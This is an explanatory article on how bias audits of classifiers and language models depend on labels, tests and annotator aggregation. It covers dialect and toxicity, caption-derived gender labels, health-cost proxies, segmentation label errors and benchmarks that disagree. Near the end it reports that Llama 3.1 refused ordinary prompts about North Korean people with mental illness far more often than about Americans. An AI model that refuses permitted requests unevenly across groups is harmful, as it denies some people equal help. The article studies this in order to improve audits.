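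The researchers then trained a model on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first model flagged 46.3 percent of those in African American English and 9.0 percent of those in the English more common among white Americans. For the second model, which detected abuse, the corresponding rates were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have formed the opposite impression of the first model, which was right about 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English and 87.5 percent of the others. Its accuracy was probably higher on the African American English tweets because annotators had called most of those tweets offensive and the model did the same.

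These false positive rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators labeled harmless tweets as offensive and the model learned to do the same, the real rate for African American English was probably higher, for the same reason as in the two-dialect example.

Sap and colleagues also ran the models on 5.4 million tweets by users who had reported their race in a survey. No one had labelled these tweets for toxicity. The models were about 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if the user was Black. To treat this as bias, the researchers assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledged that checking this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing.

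Next they tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect would change the labels annotators gave it. The annotators rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What the annotators had to go on | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
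|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. For the annotators' own reactions, only the drop after information about race was statistically significant.

An auditor using labels from the first row would count fewer of a filter's flags as mistakes than one using labels from the last. But the lower ratings are not necessarily better. A worker may give one after learning that a phrase is an ordinary greeting, but Sap and colleagues mention that a worker may also do so to avoid looking prejudiced, without understanding the phrase any better. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also encourage annotators' prejudices. About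 three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment had no separate labels from speakers of the dialect, so it can't show which row comes closest to how those speakers would read the tweets.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) soon confirmed the disparity in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a model on each of five sets of tweets, and all five models predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. But *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a model may learn to connect the dialect with abuse. Similarly, a model may treat words for social groups as signs of abuse if they appear unusually often in abusive training examples, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

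Changing the annotators' race might not be enough either. In Sap and colleagues' 2021 study of annotators' attitudes, race made no significant difference to how offensive people found the dialect. The researchers also compared Perspective's scores for 571 posts with people's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of .29 with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and .17 with those of people who held fewer. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called the comparison a pilot. If the difference holds up, Perspective would look more accurate to an auditor whose annotators held more racist beliefs.

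### Gender in captions

Gender labels for people in photographs depend on how researchers collect them, as toxicity labels do, though gender seems much simpler to label. The 2017 study of bias amplification took COCO's gender labels from captions. It labeled a picture male if at least one caption mentioned a man and none mentioned a woman.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, checked those labels. (This Zhao is not the first author of the 2017 study.) They had three online workers mark each of 28,315 people in COCO pictures as male, female or unsure, and used the majority's answer. A picture usually took the label of the largest person in it, but if someone of the other gender was more than half as large, the picture counted as showing both.

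The caption method had assigned a gender to 5,413 pictures. The direct labels matched it for 66.3 percent of these and differed for 1.4 percent, so when both methods settled on one gender, they agreed 98 percent of the time. The difficulty lies in the other 32.3 percent, about 1,750 pictures, where the caption writers named a gender but the researchers could not reliably assign one by looking at the picture, for example because the person was too small or because men and women appeared together.

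Some caption writers guessed the gender of the person pictured. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, a master's thesis (Bhargava, 2019), describes a picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Nothing in it shows the rider's gender, yet three of the five captions say "man" and the other two say "person". The caption method therefore labels the picture male. A model that guesses "man" because it has learned to expect men on motorcycles is then scored as right, and a model that guesses "woman" is scored as wrong, although the picture supports neither answer.

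A gender audit that uses these labels partly measures whether a model guesses gender the way the caption writers did. If their guesses follow a stereotype, the stereotype becomes part of the baseline for bias amplification. Because the labels are in doubt for a third of the pictures, label errors could plausibly create or hide a difference as small as the roughly four percentage points of amplification that the 2017 study found in COCO. Testing this would require recalculating the score using only pictures in which the gender is clear.

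Other results don't depend on the captions. Workers who labeled the pictures directly marked 47.4 percent as male and 21.0 percent as female, so COCO does show far more men than women. The workers' own gender also made little difference, since two workers of different genders disagreed about a person's gender hardly more often than two of the same gender. But all these labels record how people looked to strangers. No one asked the people in the photographs, who might have answered differently.

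Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, made caption labels more reliable by keeping only pictures of one person. When three people checked a sample of 400, 92 percent of the "women" labels and 95 percent of the "men" labels were correct. On a test with equal numbers of each, captioning models mistook women for men in 16.7 percent of pictures on average, and men for women in 7.7 percent. Wrong labels may account for part of both figures, but the two labels were wrong at rates too similar to easily explain the whole difference. This audit's result is more reliable than one based on all the pictures, but it does not cover pictures of groups.

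### Health costs and arrests

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. American health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, since sicker people generally need more care.

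Obermeyer and colleagues checked the same scores against two labels, the cost of a patient's care and the number of chronic illnesses.

| Label | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Those with the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Those with the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Number of chronic illnesses | Those at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

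An auditor who checked only cost would have passed the software, because patients with the same score had roughly the same costs in both groups. Checking illness as well would have shown that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor, less trust in the health system and doctors' prejudices.

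The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and 17.7 percent of them were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 percent.

Training new software with a different label had a smaller effect than the simulation. When the researchers trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The simulation's share was higher, at 46.5 percent, partly because it selected patients by their actual illnesses, which the new software had to predict. A hospital that changes only the label should therefore expect a share below 46.5 percent.

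Changing the label also makes the software worse at identifying expensive patients. Patients in the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs when the software predicted cost, but 12.1 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. A health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients would have a reason to keep cost as the label.

The number of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy, since it leaves out undiagnosed ones. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. There was also little dispute that the purpose was to help people who needed more care. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, published by Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more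 than 3.5 million patients and then helped the researchers develop a label combining cost and health. The new label reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure.

Finding a better label is harder for COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, because its data use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. Kusner and Loftus write in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that racial bias in policing can also affect the number of previous offences on a person's record, which such programs may use to make the prediction.

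Suppose 40 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 30 of those 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. A program that predicted every arrest correctly would have a perfect score in both groups when measured against arrests, but it would miss 10 people who reoffended in the first group and 20 in the second. Whether each person committed a crime is a matter of fact, so a better label exists in principle, but an auditor can only estimate how many crimes the arrest data leave out.

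People might disagree about whether a comment is toxic even if the auditor knew who wrote it, to whom and why, as they did about reclaimed slurs. Blood tests helped to show that cost was a poor measure of health need, but no similar test can show whose idea of toxicity is correct. The auditor has to choose a definition and defend it, or report the results under several sets of labels.

### The biased ruler

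Errors in labels can also mislead an auditor about whether a model is becoming fairer. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect. The paper studies segmentation, in which a model marks the part of an image that contains an object, such as a tumour. A common score divides the area that the model and the label both mark by the area that at least one of them marks. If a model marks 80 of a tumour's 100 pixels and nothing else, it scores 80 percent against a correct label, but 100 percent against a label that leaves out the same 20 pixels.

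Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, used 30,000 photographs of faces to test how the choice of labels affects an audit's result. They shrank the marked areas in some of the women's pictures, left the men's unchanged and trained models on the result. They then scored the models against both the altered and the original labels, and compared the scores for men and women.

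The measured gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points when half of the women's labels were altered and 10.0 when three quarters were, so an auditor using the altered labels would have reported a small improvement. But the gap measured against the original labels grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The models had learned to mark too small an area in women's pictures, and as more labels contained the same error, more of the models' mistakes counted as correct.

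Flawed labels can also exaggerate a gap. The table includes an experiment in which the researchers enlarged the women's marked areas. It also includes two studies of medical scans, which use the Dice score, a closely related measure of overlap.

| Groups compared | Gap by the flawed labels, in points | Gap by the better labels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, half of the women's labels shrunk | 11.4 | 5.5 |
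| Men and women, three quarters of the women's labels shrunk | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Men and women, half of the women's labels enlarged | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Youngest and oldest breast cancer patients | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Age groups in scans of the neck | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The breast cancer figures come from the 2025 study, where the label errors occurred naturally. Existing software produced the flawed labels, and 16 radiologists produced the better ones. The model did worse for younger patients by either set of labels, but the software's labels made the gap look 40 percent larger. When the researchers also trained a model on the software's labels, the gap measured with the radiologists' labels grew from 4.0 to 6.6 points. Flawed labels can therefore contribute to a disparity as well as distort its measurement.

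*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) scored one model's output for 76 neck scans twice, first against expert labels and then against labels from another model. With the expert labels, none of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was statistically significant. With the other model's labels, 11 were, all for age, although the gap between age groups was smaller.

The two models had learned from some of the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. Their agreement raised the average score from 89.7 to 97.3 percent and cut the variation within groups to about a quarter of its previous level, so a tiny difference between age groups became statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at significance would have reported a bias that the researchers considered clinically negligible. The expert labels also depended on people's choices, since a researcher without medical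 training drafted them and radiologists then revised them.

All three studies come from the same research group in Denmark, and the face experiments used artificial errors, so the size of the distortion in other datasets may be quite different. The researchers could calculate the distortion because they had better labels for comparison. A real audit may have only the flawed labels, and the auditor could then calculate the 11.4 and the 10.0 but not the 5.5 and the 17.0.

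Parikh and colleagues propose a partial substitute in the 2026 face study. They train a model on some pictures, then look for pixels in other pictures where it confidently disagrees with the label. The estimated error rate for women was 3.1 percent before they altered any labels, 9.3 percent when they altered a quarter of the women's labels, and 15.0 percent when they altered half. The rate for men stayed near 3 percent. The warning became weaker when they altered all the women's labels, because the model had learned the error too. Having experts check a small sample of labels would confirm errors more directly.

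The method also has trouble distinguishing bad labels from difficult pictures. In unaltered photographs of skin lesions, it estimated error rates of 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin. The annotators may have marked lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder for a model to recognise.

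## How can a bias test be checked when no right answer is agreed?

The researchers who shrank the marked areas in women's pictures could calculate how far the bad labels misled an audit, because they had introduced the errors themselves. Developers of tools that search for bias similarly plant a correlation in a dataset and check whether the tool finds it. When no one knows the answer in advance, researchers can run several tests of the same bias and see whether the results agree.

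### Coloured digits, waterbirds and blond hair

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with planted colours. Nearly all the training pictures of a digit share one colour, so a model can get most of them right by looking only at the colour. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) trained ordinary models on versions in which the background carried the colour. When 99 percent of the training pictures had their digit's usual colour, the model recognised every test digit on its usual background but only 5.4 percent of those on another background. The latter figure rose to 55.1 percent when 95 percent of the training pictures had the usual colour.

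*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) used two other common test cases. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. On average, 95 percent of the training pictures with a given background show the matching kind of bird. The other case uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to test whether a model can tell if each person is blond. Nobody deliberately added a correlation to these photographs, but 98 percent of the men in the training pictures are not blond. Researchers can treat this correlation as a known answer because CelebA labels both hair colour and gender. An ordinary model trained by Li and colleagues averaged 79.8 percent accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour, but only 37.9 percent on the worst of them.

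A discovery tool gets the pictures and the labels for the task, but no labels for background colour, scenery or gender. It has to find the pictures that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land. To calculate a common score, precision@10, researchers take each group of pattern-breaking pictures they know about and find the tool's best match for it. They work out what share of the top ten pictures in that match belong to the group, then average the shares over all the known groups. For example, if there are two known groups, and the top ten pictures include nine correct ones for waterbirds on land and ten for landbirds on water, the tool scores .95.

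The tool built by Yenamandra and colleagues first trains a deliberately restricted model to rely as much as possible on the easy correlation, then sorts the pictures into groups using what that model learned. It scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and .9 on the hair-colour task, the same as an older tool called Domino. Both did worse on NICO++, a set of photographs of six kinds of subject, each shown mostly in one setting, with 30 combinations of subject and setting that break the pattern. On this set, the new tool scored between .56 and .62, and Domino between .24 and .27.

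Precision@10 is a generous measure, because it uses the known answer to pick the tool's best group and ignores the others. The tool proposes 36 groups for each kind of subject, or 216 for NICO++. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have to work out which deserve attention. Yenamandra and colleagues acknowledge this limit and help by listing the groups with the lowest accuracy first.

A tool can also pass a test with one planted correlation and fail a test with two, and real photographs contain far more than two. Li and colleagues coloured the background behind each digit so that the left side matched the digit 99 percent of the time and the right side 95 percent. An earlier method, LfF, detected the left colour perfectly but did no better than guessing on the right one. Their own tool, DebiAN, initially detected both with 60 to 70 percent accuracy.

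### From misclassified pictures to keywords

Most of these tools return groups of pictures, and a person has to work out what the pictures have in common. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, built a tool called B2T, short for "bias-to-text", that suggests a name for the pattern. It works in four steps:

1. B2T runs the trained model on pictures with known labels and collects the ones it gets wrong, separately for each class.
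2. A captioning program describes each of these pictures in a sentence.
3. Another program extracts common keywords from the captions.
4. CLIP, the model that links pictures and text, measures how closely each keyword matches the misclassified pictures and how closely it matches the correctly classified ones.

The difference is the keyword's score:

score(keyword) = similarity to misclassified pictures − similarity to correctly classified pictures

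The captions for waterbird pictures that a model mistook for landbirds contained words such as "bird", "species" and "bamboo". "Bird" scored close to zero because it fits the correctly classified pictures equally well. "Bamboo" scored 2.85, which suggested that the land backgrounds caused the errors. For the blond class in CelebA, B2T produced the keyword "man". The model had learned to connect blond hair with women, so the blond people it missed were men.

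Kim and colleagues then applied B2T to datasets in which nobody had specified what it should find. In ImageNet, a large, general photo collection, the keyword "flower" showed that a model labelled ants on flowers as bees. In Dollar Street, which shows household objects from countries with different incomes, the keywords included "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves. The model failed on wardrobes in dark rooms and on traditional stoves, both common in pictures from poorer countries.

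Both findings are real failures, but mislabelling an ant wrongs nobody, while the errors on wardrobes and stoves mean that the software works less well for poorer people. B2T's score doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures only how similar words and pictures are. The keywords also depend on the captioning program, which described somebody's home as a cave. Yenamandra and colleagues criticise an earlier version of B2T for not controlling for bias in the outside models it relies on.

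A later tool, from Zhang, Fryer and colleagues' *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (2024), starts from the dataset instead of a model's mistakes. It splits the captions of all the pictures into short phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates how strongly each pair of groups is correlated. A person can then review the most strongly correlated pairs and decide which to correct.

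Zhang and colleagues sorted the correlations themselves. They called the links between teeth and smiles, waves and the ocean, and frisbees and games benign. They called the links between cats and couches, kites and people, and smiling and gender spurious. They judged a correlation by whether it would hold in other pictures, so that a model could safely rely on it. Under this criterion, the cat and couch link and the smiling and gender link are both spurious, although only the second concerns a social group.

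A correlated pair that looks harmless can still reduce a model's accuracy. A model trained to recognise televisions was right about 72.6 percent of the pictures that showed a chair but no television, but averaged 89.3 percent across the four combinations of chair and television being present or absent. After Zhang and colleagues reduced the correlation between chairs and televisions in training, the lowest accuracy for any combination rose to 84.2 percent. A developer who wants an accurate television detector would fix this problem, even though an auditor looking for discrimination would ignore it.

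### Discoveries that nobody can score

Testing a tool on planted correlations shows whether it can find that kind of pattern, but reveals much less about the reliability of what it reports from ordinary photographs. In CelebA, DebiAN found that a model for guessing gender was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible. In a collection of scenes, it found that a model did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants. Li and colleagues admit that such findings are hard to quantify, because the datasets have no labels for visible hair or bed size. They relied on maps of which parts of each picture had influenced the tool.

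There is also indirect evidence about hair. A gender model corrected with DebiAN averaged 60.5 percent accuracy on computer-generated faces balanced by hair length, up from 55.1 percent without the correction. This supports the finding, but this test was possible only because someone had already built a test set for hair length. No such set would exist for a bias that nobody expected.

DebiAN also has a built-in definition of bias. It divides pictures of the same class into two groups so that the model's performance differs as much as possible between them. Li and colleagues note that it would find nothing if a dataset contained no short-haired women, because there would be no second group to compare. They add that no tool that defines bias with an equation can identify harms the equation leaves out, such as discrimination against historically disadvantaged groups. High scores on Waterbirds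 therefore justify trusting a tool to find correlations that cause errors, but not to tell which correlations harm people, because the answer key for Waterbirds contains no harms.

### Ten tests of ten models

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure something like anxiety, which has no answer key. They check whether a new questionnaire gives similar results to other measures of anxiety (convergent validity) and different results from measures of other things, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity).

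Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared bias tests in this way in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They rebuilt ten tests of gender bias about occupations and gave them all to the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each test had 12 to 40 questions, for a total of 268. Two of the tests, BiasLab and the hiring test, were their own.

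On two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, the models almost always gave neutral answers such as "unknown" or "equal". The table shows the other eight tests. A positive direction means the answers favoured men or fitted a stereotype, and a negative direction means they favoured women. Reliability is how closely the model rankings from two halves of the same test match, with 1 for a perfect match.

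| Test | What the model does | Average size of bias | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes imaginary people | .57 | +.57 | .39 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | .39 | −.37 | .56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | .38 | −.38 | .11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | .27 | +.27 | .57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | .19 | +.19 | .04 |
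| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | .14 | −.04 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a text | .06 | −.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | .04 | .00 | None |

Guey and colleagues measured the size of bias by averaging the models' scores without their plus or minus signs. Such an average is above zero even if a test records only noise, so confidence intervals that exclude zero are not enough to support their conclusion that all eight tests detect bias. For Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, the direction of the bias was no more consistent than chance. The evidence is much firmer for the first five tests in the table, where the direction stayed the same in at least 95 percent of the samples redrawn from the questions.

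Statisticians use rank correlation to compare rankings. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C from most to least biased, and another ranks them A, C, B. The tests agree on the order of two pairs (A and B, A and C) and disagree on one (B and C). Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (2 − 1)/3 = .33. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's W measures agreement among many rankings at once and ranges from 0 to 1.

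Across the eight tests, W was .07 and the average tau was −.05. Random rankings would have agreed at least this well 83 percent of the time. Leaving out BiasLab made almost no difference. These figures cover nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer the hiring test. Mistral Large, for example, had the strongest bias of all the models on Marked Personas and WinoBias, but it was the only one to score exactly zero on the hiring test. A company choosing a model would therefore rank it first if it used the hiring test and last if it used WinoBias.

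With so few models and tests, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The same pattern appeared when Guey and colleagues tested for bias about social class (W = .10). For age, the tests agreed more than chance would explain (W = .32, p = .012). But that result covered only seven models and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers dropped tests on which nearly all models gave neutral answers.

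### Faulty tests or different things?

The tests might disagree because each is too imprecise to rank models this similar. At most 12 percent of the variation in any test's scores reflected differences between the models, and the rest depended on the particular questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that Marked Personas would need about 248 questions instead of 40 to reach a reliability of .8, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32.

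Guey and colleagues checked whether imprecision alone explained the disagreement between tests by adding six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it did, larger differences between models should make the tests both more reliable and more alike. Reliability rose from .39 to .71 for Marked Personas, from .11 to .22 for BiasLab and from .04 to .13 for OpinionQA. But agreement between tests did not rise above chance, even among the six weaker models alone. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests measure different things.

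The argument has a gap, because tests with reliabilities of .22 and .13 can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. Even then, the standard formula gives an expected correlation of only about .17, the square root of .22 × .13. The two most reliable tests, WinoBias and the hiring test, might have given a clearer answer, but the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

The directions in the table are better evidence. Models gave answers that fitted stereotypes favouring men when they wrote freely about people or interpreted a pronoun, but they favoured women when they had to choose between equal candidates. For social class, models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, yet their descriptions of imaginary people still tended to fit the stereotype. Random error would not produce such large and consistent differences in opposite directions. A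 model can evidently write stereotyped descriptions and also favour women in a forced choice, so "gender bias" covers at least two kinds of behaviour. It is unclear whether poor reliability or different subject matter explains more of the disagreement over rankings.

### What bias benchmarks have in common

Researchers doubted such tests before today's models existed. Two early benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, checked whether a language model preferred stereotypical sentences to anti-stereotypical ones. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and other researchers catalogued pitfalls in fairness benchmarks and found that many lacked a clear definition of what they measured. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper on construct validity, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to Abdullah X's *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026),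 the review found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored abstract concepts.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the problem on a larger scale, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared their rankings of the models. Benchmarks of the same ability usually gave similar rankings, but the correlations among bias benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

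Model rankings by accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just reason badly. An improvement in accuracy from one model to the next could therefore come from better reasoning, with no change in how the model treats women and men. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

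In another benchmark, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. It penalises differences between groups' predicted incomes, so its reference standard is equal shares. Models that scored well on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on it, perhaps because they had learned more about how incomes actually differ. Someone who prefers real-world shares as the standard would say this benchmark penalises accurate predictions.

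Model rankings also depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it asked about. The rankings from BBQ's gender questions were closer to those from its race questions than to those from another benchmark's gender questions. Across a wider set of benchmarks, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

Weak agreement with other bias tests does not by itself prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Bias could also be a mixture of things that need not be correlated. That defence works for an overall score made of several tests, but not for a company that publishes the result of one test and calls it "bias".

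### Five ways to ask the same question

The same test can give different results when its wording changes. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording the question five ways with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of model-stereotype pairs. Some of this was chance, since models sometimes answer an identical question differently when asked again. With three attempts in each condition, answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases when the wording varied and 6.3 percent when it did not.

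Rewording rarely changed the overall ranking of the models much, but changing the task did. Gan and colleagues presented the same stereotypes in four formats, including ones modelled on BBQ and StereoSet. Nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped places depending on the format.

They also found a way to make a score more stable without collecting more answers. An audit that put 200 stereotypes to a model in a single wording missed the average over all 360 wordings by 10.6 percentage points. An audit that spread the same number of answers randomly over many wordings and tasks missed it by 1.9 points, and it put 4.8 percent of model pairs in the wrong order instead of 20.6 percent. The average is not the truth about a model, because the researchers chose which wordings to include, but it is clearly better than a result that depends on one wording.

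### Surnames and decisions

Many bias tests measure what a model associates with a group, on the assumption that this affects how it treats people. Abdullah X tested the assumption with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. Given only a person's surname, eight models divided 100 points between higher-status and lower-status outcomes, such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight gave the higher-status outcomes more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 to 62 points and was statistically significant for seven of the models.

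The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's record stayed the same while the surname changed. For five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. Across all eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (r = .20, p = .63).

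Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation well, and when nearly all the effects on decisions are close to zero, there is little variation to predict. The finding that the surnames barely affected the scores is better supported, but it may not apply to other decisions. These models could use each applicant's qualifications, whereas the hiring test used by Guey and colleagues offered two equally qualified candidates, and the models showed a strong preference. Abdullah X also cites studies in which applicants' names did change hiring and salary recommendations. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats job applicants should therefore test it on job applications that differ in realistic ways.

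In this case, both tests may be valid. A model that links a surname with private schools has learned something about Chilean society. Someone worried about representational harm may object to the link itself, while someone worried about who gets the job will care only about the hiring decisions.

### Refusals without a score

Agreement between tests can also mislead, because tests built the same way can all miss the same thing. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small language models about people with a history of mental illness who were either American or North Korean. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about things like renting a room to the person. Another asked what someone should do in areas such as housing assistance.

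Two of the models answered everything. The third, Llama 3.1, often replied with a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request."

| Prompts | Refusals, North Korean | Refusals, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about a person | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What to do for a person | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Many audits discard refusals before scoring, since a polite refusal contains nothing to score. Kashif and colleagues kept the refusals and scored all the answers with two word-list tools, a trained toxicity detector and four language models acting as judges. None of the seven detected that the model refused more often for some groups than for others. One word-list tool rated the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans without the refusals, and 1.95 times as biased with them. The model refused more often when asked about North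 Koreans, so including the refusals made its treatment of them look better.

The other word list showed a larger gap once refusals were included, but only by accident. The list contained the word "can", and its software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal counted as offensive. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed "can" from the list. Their own filter for detecting refusals also mishandled apostrophes. At first it recognised only straight ones, so it missed 20 refusals to North Korean prompts in which Llama had used curly ones. Without those 20, the ratio in the table's last row would have been 1.15.

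A better word list or judge would not solve this, because each tool scores one answer at a time and the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the groups. Counting refusals separately for each group reveals it. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing those counts next to the bias scores. Guey and colleagues propose something similar after Claude Sonnet 4 refused to use names to choose between job candidates, which they consider arguably the right answer. Scoring that refusal as "least biased" would reward a model for not answering, but excluding it would drop the model from the ranking for behaving well.

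## Whose judgement should count when people disagree?

In the example of the two dialects, a filter had a false positive rate of zero by the majority's labels and 13 percent by the labels of the first dialect's speakers. Which figure an auditor should report depends on whose labels count as the ground truth, and more tests would not settle that. Some researchers and companies rely on the majority of annotators, some on trained experts who apply a written policy, and some on the people a label or an error concerns. Others keep everyone's answers instead of picking one group.

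### The majority

Majority voting is good at correcting occasional mistakes. If a question has a right answer and five annotators each give it 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. On questions of values, the case for voting is that it counts everyone's view equally and nobody has to justify giving one annotator more say than another.

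Reliability weighting gives more weight in the vote to annotators who make fewer mistakes. Xu and Jurgens trace it to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the labels and each annotator's error rates together. A program can start from the majority's labels, work out how often each annotator disagrees with them, recalculate the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeat until the labels stop changing. An annotator who is right 95 percent of the time can then outvote two who are each right 60 percent.

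But the program has no answer key, so it infers each annotator's reliability largely from their agreement with the others. An annotator who is alone in recognising a coded insult will look careless, and their labels will count for less. Xu and Jurgens note that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, even when the item itself is ambiguous. Defenders can reply that the approach need not assume one truth for everybody. NUTMEG, a 2025 method in the same survey, estimates a separate label for each demographic group. That preserves the minority's answer, but someone still has to choose between the groups' labels.

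A vote can also magnify a leaning that annotators share. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, measure this with the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups' items that receive a given label:

gap = |P(label = 1 | group 1) − P(label = 1 | group 0)|

Suppose all the comments in two dialects are borderline, and each annotator, independently of the others, has a 50 percent chance of calling a comment toxic if it is in the first dialect and a 60 percent chance if it is in the second.

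| Who decides | Toxic, first dialect | Toxic, second dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Majority of 5 | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| Majority of 25 | 50% | 85% | 35 points |

Adding annotators cancels their random errors but strengthens the leaning they share. However, Singer and colleagues also prove that if enough annotators are reliable for both groups, the gap in a large crowd's labels approaches the gap in the true labels. This helps only where true labels exist, and even then someone may consider the true gap unfair.

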